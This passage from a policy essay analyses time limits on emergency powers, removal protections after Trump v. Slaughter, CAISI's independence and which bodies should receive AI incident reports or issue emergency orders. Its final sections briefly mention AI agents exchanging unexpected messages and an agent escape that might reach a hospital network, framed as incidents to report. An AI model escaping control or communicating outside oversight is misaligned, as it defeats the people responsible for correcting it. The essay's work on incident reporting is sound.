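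Ferejohn and Pasquino also observe that modern democracies seldom use the emergency clauses in their constitutions and instead pass ordinary statutes that give the executive extra powers, as Congress did in 2001. Such statutes keep the legislature involved, but they can easily become permanent.

In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that courts and legislatures should defer to the executive in an emergency because it knows more and acts faster, so their interference is more likely to worsen policy than improve it. They add that judges and legislators can panic too. They also doubt that emergency powers only ever grow, since American governments have often relaxed wartime restrictions when the danger passed. In a later book, *The Executive Unbound*, they argue that elections and public opinion restrain presidents more than statutes do.

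The history of the National Emergencies Act gives them some support, since its legal limits have done little to end emergencies. The Fable 5 controls had no expiry date, yet they ended quickly after public criticism and private negotiation. But political pressure depends on people knowing that the powers are in use. Few voters know that the Iran emergency exists, and the public could not object to the phone records programme while it was secret. Relaxation can also be very slow. Ackerman points out that Congress did not compensate the Japanese Americans detained in the Second World War until 1988.

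The argument from expertise is also weaker for AI than for terrorism. A president usually knows more about a terrorist plot than a judge does, but the developer often knows more about a dangerous model than either of them. If a judge can question the developer's engineers as well as the government's, a quick hearing might improve the decision.

### Evidence from other countries

The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have tested whether emergency powers help. Nine out of ten constitutions contain emergency provisions. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (2018) compares these provisions around the world and builds an index from features such as who can declare an emergency, who must approve it, and what extra powers the government gains.

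*Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022) compares deaths from natural disasters across countries. After accounting for the severity of each disaster, Bjørnskov and Voigt found that more people died where the constitution gave the executive more emergency powers. They had not expected this, and they think the most plausible explanation is that some governments use a disaster as a pretext to increase their own power. They also found that basic human rights suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency.

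These results count against the assumption that a stronger executive will respond better, but they don't prove that the powers caused the deaths. A country with weak institutions might both write a generous emergency clause and build unsafe houses. Floods and earthquakes also differ from AI incidents, and the studies cover constitutional powers, whereas an American AI power would come from a statute. The finding about easy declarations is probably the more useful one for legislators, because they can set the threshold for declaring an emergency.

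### Which limits have worked

The limits in the table differ mainly in whose agreement an extension requires.

| Power and time limit | Who must agree to extend it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Roman dictatorship, six months | Nobody could extend it | About 90 dictators complied over 300 years |
| US national emergency, one year | The president alone | 51 in force in November 2026 |
| Israeli state of emergency, one year | A simple majority in parliament | Still in force in 2004, after 56 years |
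| Patriot Act surveillance provisions, various dates | Both houses of Congress and the president | 14 of 16 became permanent; two lapsed in 2020 |
| UK Coronavirus Act, two years for most temporary powers | Ministers, with Parliament's approval | Most had expired by the end of March 2022 |
| UK emergency regulations, 30 days | Ministers make new ones, and both houses approve them | No use in the Act's first 20 years |

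A time limit does little if the official who holds the power can extend it alone. Requiring a legislature's approval helps, but a simple majority may renew a power out of habit or make it permanent. A fixed term with no renewal has the best record, but it is also the riskiest rule if the danger outlasts the term. Ackerman's proposal to require a larger majority for each renewal is a reasonable compromise, although no country has tried it in full.

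American reformers mostly want to reverse the National Emergencies Act's default, so that an emergency ends unless Congress approves it. The Brennan Center would give Congress 30 days to do so, as would a 2019 bill, the ARTICLE ONE Act. Legal scholars Ilya Somin (*How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, 2026) and Joshua Braver would allow 10 to 14 days, depending on whether Congress is in session, EconoTimes reports. *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of "National Emergencies"* (Aftergood, 2019) notes that Congress's budget office expected Congress to approve most emergencies anyway, though presidents might declare fewer or shorter ones. The version of the act described in *Article One Act* (Rep. Roy's office, 2026) would also stop a president from declaring a new emergency over the same circumstances, which happened with the Russian uranium deal.

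Diamond thinks Trump would almost certainly veto any such reform. A president may be more willing to accept limits on a power that no president has yet held, which is a good reason to write those limits into an AI statute from the start.

### How an AI emergency differs

Ackerman would let an executive act alone for one week while the legislature is in session. An AI incident like the Hugging Face breach can be over sooner than that, so these limits can only affect what happens after the executive's first order. The FRONTIER Act allows 45 days for a provisional order, more than six times as long as Ackerman's limit.

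But Congress could not sensibly vote every two months on every restricted model. A judge could approve the first extensions, and Congress could vote only on orders that last longer than six months. Those votes should probably require more than a simple majority, because otherwise an administration whose party controls both houses could keep a rival's model off the market indefinitely.

Secrecy makes it harder to tell whether an AI emergency has ended than it was for most older emergencies. A legislator can see whether a flood has receded, but not whether a model can still help someone make a biological weapon, because the evidence may be classified or belong to the company. Unless some members of Congress, including members of the opposition, and their technical staff could examine that evidence before each vote, Congress would be as poorly informed as it was when it voted on the collection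 of phone records.

The danger may also never pass. Ackerman expects the public's need for reassurance to fade, making it safe to let a minority end the emergency. But a model that can design a weapon will be just as capable in a year, and a fifth of the legislature could then force its release. If the developer cannot repair the model, the government needs a permanent rule, which Congress should debate and pass as ordinary law. The rule could ban a specified capability or require a specified safeguard. That would be much safer than making an official's emergency discretion permanent, as Congress did with most of the temporary Patriot Act powers.

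Even a short order may in effect be permanent for the company. Developers replace their models within months, so a model kept off the market by a 90-day order that is renewed once may have no customers left when the order ends. A court might then dismiss the company's lawsuit because there was nothing left to decide. Congress could tell courts to rule on expired orders anyway, so that officials would know the limits next time.

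Finally, the monitoring systems that officials build for an emergency can outlast it, as Rozenshtein warned, just as the Patriot Act powers continued in existing investigations after they formally expired. An AI statute could require officials to shut down these systems when the order they support expires, and to delete the data unless a court needs it as evidence.

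## Whether a host institution can stay independent and trusted

Deadlines and deletion rules help only if someone can check whether officials follow them and publicly report violations without being fired. The United States long protected the leaders of some agencies by barring the president from dismissing them without good reason. In June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down that protection for a major regulator, and its reasoning probably applies to most similar agencies, so a new AI institution will need other defences.

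### The parts of independence

At least six things determine how independent an institution is:

- **Appointment:** who chooses its leaders, and who else must agree.
- **Removal:** who can dismiss the leaders and staff, and for what reasons.
- **Budget:** where the money comes from, and who can cut it off.
- **Staff:** whether it can hire and keep its own experts.
- **Legal duties:** what it must do even if its political superiors object.
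- **Publication:** whether it can release its findings without permission.

An institution can do well on some measures of independence and trust and badly on others. The Cyber Safety Review Board published a harsh report on Microsoft, but a single department could dismiss its members and eventually did. Concerns also differ between groups. A frontier developer will want to know who can read a candid report it submits and whether its trade secrets will become public, while the party out of power will care more about who can appoint and dismiss the institution's leaders.

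An agency with the power to shut down AI models can be too independent. If nobody could dismiss, defund or overrule it, nobody could correct its mistakes.

### How the president gained the power to dismiss

The modern law on dismissals starts with *Myers v. United States* (1926). President Wilson had fired Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate consent that a statute required. The Supreme Court held that presidents may dismiss executive officials at will.

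The Court made an exception nine years later in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. President Roosevelt had fired a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), although the law allowed this only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Court ruled against Roosevelt, reasoning that the FTC's work mostly resembled that of a legislature or a court. Dozens of agencies have since had board members with similar protection.

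In March 2025, President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. Slaughter sued and won in the district court. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court reversed that decision six to three and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

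The majority opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) starts from the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to one president. In the Court's view, anyone who exercises part of that power must answer to the president, who can therefore fire them. The Federal Trade Commission exercises it by writing binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing in the government's name. Chief Justice Roberts added that voters need to know whom to blame, and that agencies free of the president's control don't escape politics because they tend to depend more on Congress.

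Justice Sotomayor's dissent objected that the ruling upset a practice dating back to 1887, when Congress created the first modern independent agency. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), she also asked why only an agency that influences monetary policy should escape the new rule. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court had upheld removal protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", and an AI agency could hardly claim a comparable history.

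A more promising exception concerns gathering information. The majority noted that powers "of an investigative and informative nature" may only help Congress to legislate, and that Congress may create independent agencies to assist it. Justice Thomas did not join the passage on investigative powers. But an agency that "executes" a law against private parties exercises executive power. Under that test, the president must be able to dismiss anyone who fines a developer or suspends a model, but perhaps not someone who only gathers facts for Congress.

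Congress also has to write any protection against dismissal carefully, because when the Court strikes one down, it has tended to leave the rest of the statute in force. If Congress gave an AI board sweeping powers because the board was supposed to be independent, the board could lose its independence and keep the powers. Justice Gorsuch pointed out that Congress might need a veto-proof majority to take them back. To reduce that risk, Congress could provide in the statute that the powers lapse if the Court strikes down the protection.

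### Two dismissals at the transportation safety board

The NTSB looked like a good candidate for the information exception because it investigates accidents but cannot regulate. On 5 May 2025, a White House personnel official emailed board member Alvin Brown to say that his position had ended, effective immediately. The official gave no reason, although the board's statute requires one. Brown sued, but his main claim had to wait until the Supreme Court decided Slaughter's case. On 31 October 2026, a district judge dismissed the lawsuit, holding that the board's members exercise executive power, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*.

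The Senate had already filled Brown's seat. In February 2026, it voted 50–45 along party lines to confirm John DeLeeuw, a pilot and American Airlines executive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Confirms Trump's Nominee to Replace Fired NTSB Democrat* (2026).

The next member dismissed was a Republican, Todd Inman, who had represented the board at the scene of the January 2025 collision near Washington. He said the White House fired him without explanation (Reuters, *Todd Inman*, 2026). The White House later defended the decision by alleging misconduct, while Inman called it a "political hit job" (Funk, *Trump fires NTSB member who calls it a ‘political hit job’*, 2026).

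Despite these dismissals, the board was still publicly criticising the FAA's answers to its recommendations in September 2026. Its reputation and habit of publishing evidently give it some protection that does not depend on dismissal law. But every member now knows that a president can remove them during an investigation, and a new AI board would not have a comparable reputation.

An AI board might still have a better legal claim to protection than the NTSB. The NTSB also hears appeals from pilots who have lost their licences, and the Supreme Court treats deciding such cases as executive work. Congress could leave that duty out of an AI board's job. The ruling against Brown came from a single district judge, and another court could disagree. But it would be unwise to build the whole institution on the hope that courts will protect it.

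Congress can also require the Senate to confirm an agency's leaders, set procedures the agency must follow before it acts, and require a minimum number of members to be present, according to the Congressional Research Service. The NTSB already has such a quorum rule. On a board divided between the parties, Congress could require more than a simple majority, so that the president's party would need at least one vote from the other side.

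A president who dislikes an investigation could defeat either voting rule by dismissing board members. Dismissing enough of them and nominating no replacements would leave the board without a quorum. If the rule counts only members still in office, the president could defeat it by dismissing the opposition's members. Congress could therefore let career staff publish a factual report whenever the board cannot meet. The report would present the evidence without assigning blame.

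That plan requires staff whom the president cannot easily fire, and that protection is also uncertain. The Court did not say whether a president can directly dismiss "inferior officers", who work under a more senior official and can be appointed by a department head. The Congressional Research Service thinks the ruling could also affect ordinary civil servants. In December 2026, a judge let an immigration judge challenge a dismissal that the administration had based on the president's constitutional powers (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*). Other former immigration judges have brought similar cases.

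### How independent CAISI is

CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. His administration announced it in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the department's standards agency. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and told it to focus on national security risks and American competitiveness.

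It therefore outlived Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked at the start of his term. But its survival depended on the new administration finding it useful. In June 2026 it still had no statute of its own, so a Secretary could have changed its mission again.

The draft Great American AI Act would have given CAISI a firmer basis. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office shows how the draft would have affected each part of CAISI's independence.

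| Part of independence | What the June 2026 draft provided | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The Commerce Secretary appoints the director | No check from the Senate |
| Removal | No stated protection for the director | The Secretary could probably dismiss the director at will |
| Budget | $100 million a year for 2027–2029, plus fees from auditors and large developers | About ten times its recent funding, if Congress supplied the money |
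| Staff | Special authority to hire experts and pay them above the usual federal scale | Easier to compete with AI companies |
| Legal duties | Test AI systems, receive incident reports and license auditors | A Secretary could not simply drop these tasks |
| Publication | No stated right to publish findings without approval | Depends on the Secretary |

The $100 million was only an authorisation, so Congress would still have had to appropriate the money each year and could have provided less. Fees would have made CAISI less dependent on those annual decisions, but only a few companies are large enough to pay them, so a dispute with one could have left it short of money. A fee fixed in advance by law would be safer than one that companies negotiate. The draft's three-year sunset applied only to the preemption of state law, so CAISI would have continued.

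The FRONTIER Act would instead give most of these duties to the Under Secretary for AI Security. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*. The power to appoint an official normally includes the power to dismiss them.

Congress probably could not change that by requiring a good reason for dismissal. The Supreme Court has twice upheld such limits for officials whom a department head appoints. But it later confined those rulings to officials with "limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority", and the Under Secretary would have both kinds of authority. Senate confirmation would let senators reject a partisan nominee, but it would not protect a good official who later displeased the Secretary.

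CAISI's position in the Commerce Department also affects how far companies can trust it. When a Commerce official defended the controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 model, he named CAISI as the body that assesses such risks. A developer that lets CAISI test a model must therefore consider that the results might support a restriction, as they should if the model is dangerous. But an engineer who wants to admit a mistake in confidence would do better to go elsewhere.

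### Whom the public trusts

Neither the government nor the industry starts with much public confidence. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults in August 2024, 62 percent said they had "not too much" or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 percent said the same about US companies developing and using AI responsibly (*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

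Americans' trust in their government to regulate AI differs by party. In March 2025, Pew asked 3,605 American adults whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, and 44 percent did while 47 percent did not. Among Republicans, 54 percent did, compared with 36 percent of Democrats. A Republican was president at the time, so the gap may partly reflect opinions of him. If so, an institution that is visibly part of the administration will probably gain and lose supporters each time the president changes.

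*Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025), a Gallup survey of about 3,100 adults in spring 2025, found more support for outsiders. When asked who should test AI systems for safety, 72 percent chose independent experts and 48 percent chose the government, with more than one answer allowed. This is encouraging for auditors and universities, but "independent experts" sounds appealing and doesn't refer to any real institution. Support might fall once people learned who paid the experts. All three surveys also predate the incidents of 2026.

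### Hosts outside the executive branch

If the president can dismiss the head of almost any regulator, some of the work could go to institutions outside the executive branch. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* argues for this, saying that AI laws should still work when the executive branch neglects or abuses them, just as an aircraft can land after losing an engine.

One of its examples is the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress nonpartisan technical advice from 1972 until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. A revived office could help legislators judge a claim about a dangerous model without relying on the agencies or on lobbyists. A Democratic and a Republican senator introduced a bill to revive it, and the right-leaning R Street Institute has supported the idea. But the office's history shows that Congress can defund an institution that answers to it.

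Asterisk also proposes a legally protected network of technical experts, based at the FTC, to help state attorneys general. The FTC looks like a much weaker host after *Slaughter*, because it lost its protection from the president. A group of universities or states could run the network instead, though it would need steady funding. A drawback of dispersing authority, according to the essay, is that it would slow down a good administration as well as a bad one.

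The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, is in a stronger position. Its head, the Comptroller General, serves for 15 years, and only Congress can end the term early. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* says *Slaughter*'s new rule on dismissal might not apply to legislative-branch agencies.

The GAO's independence from the president also limits what it can do. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot give executive power to an official it can remove, such as the head of the GAO. The GAO could hold copies of incident reports and investigate whether the Commerce Department ignored them, but it could not suspend a model.

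### Matching hosts to tasks

The table compares nine possible hosts under current American law. National academies are private bodies of leading scientists that advise the government.

| Host | Receiving reports | Judging the danger | Finding the cause | Emergency orders | Main threat to its independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security agencies | Good for attacks in progress | Strong on hacking and foreign threats | Suited to deliberate attacks | Should advise | The president directs them, and much of their work is secret |
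| CAISI | Has the right expertise, but sits beside officials who can restrict models | Probably the best civilian choice, with more staff | Could not credibly investigate its own department | Should supply the technical assessment | The Commerce Secretary controls it |
| Investigation board | Good for near misses | Would need to borrow secure computers | Best choice | Should have no such power | The president can probably dismiss its members |
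| GAO | Could keep copies for Congress | Limited | Best for the government's own mistakes | Cannot constitutionally issue them | Congress controls its budget |
| Courts | Unsuitable | Can test both sides' evidence | Only as far as a lawsuit requires | Best for approving and reviewing them | Little, but judges depend on the evidence before them |
| National academies | Unsuitable for urgent reports | Could study what the warning thresholds should be | Useful for slow, broad studies | None | Heavy reliance on federal contracts |
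| Universities | Could run a confidential system for near misses | Have experts, but need access to models | Could lend specialists to a board | None | Federal grants, and companies that control access |
| State emergency offices | Useful as a backup | Usually lack AI specialists | Limited | Could direct local services, but not control a national model | Federal preemption |
| Licensed auditors | Can find problems that nobody has reported | Good, if they have full access | Can supply evidence | Can refer a case to the Secretary | The developer chooses and pays them |

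No host meets every criterion. Courts have the strongest legal protection because federal judges serve for life, but they cannot monitor for incidents around the clock. Security agencies can, but a company or a political opponent would have trouble checking their claims. CAISI is strongest at testing, and it would be easier to trust if someone else decided what to do with the results.

These limits are partly specific to the United States. Britain's AI Security Institute also belongs to a government department, but Parliament could protect its director from dismissal by passing an ordinary law. A protected director would still need a budget and a right to publish.

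### Why the host for reports may be wrong for emergency orders

The OpenAI team that noticed the agents' messages in May would have taken a risk by reporting them to an official who could also suspend the model. The company's lawyers would probably have wanted to review the report first, and the engineers might reasonably have decided that such a small oddity was not worth the risk. They would have had much less to lose by telling a university or an investigation board that had no power over the model.

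This is why American pilots report their mistakes to NASA instead of the FAA. The same qualities would make NASA a poor choice for grounding aircraft, because it would have to act against people who had trusted it, and pilots would soon stop reporting.

An official who issues emergency orders needs almost the opposite qualities. The official must be able to act within hours and compel a company to obey, and someone must be responsible if the order is a mistake. Roberts's argument about accountability is most persuasive here. A cabinet secretary who wrongly shuts down a model that hospitals depend on should have to answer to the president, Congress and the voters, and a judge should be able to overturn the order. A university could not take on that responsibility, and few people would want it to.

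Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary who issues the orders could dismiss the Under Secretary who receives the reports, so an internal rule against sharing the reports would do little to reassure companies.

Separating the hosts can delay a response, because the office that first hears about a danger may not be the one that can stop it. Australia lost time this way when OpenAI's warning reached the wrong inbox. Congress could limit these delays by requiring developers to report imminent dangers directly to the Secretary, with copies to the GAO, and letting engineers report near misses to a confidential host.

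Some reports would belong in both places. An engineer might describe an apparently harmless escape, and the host's analysts might realise that the same agents could be inside a hospital network. NASA can warn the FAA about a hazard without naming the pilot, but the Secretary would need to know which company's model to stop. The host would have to identify the company, though it could still withhold the engineer's name. Its rules should state this before anyone files a report, and should let the host identify a company only when it has written evidence of imminent danger. Otherwise, engineers would learn in the first emergency that the promise of confidentiality protected them less than they had thought.
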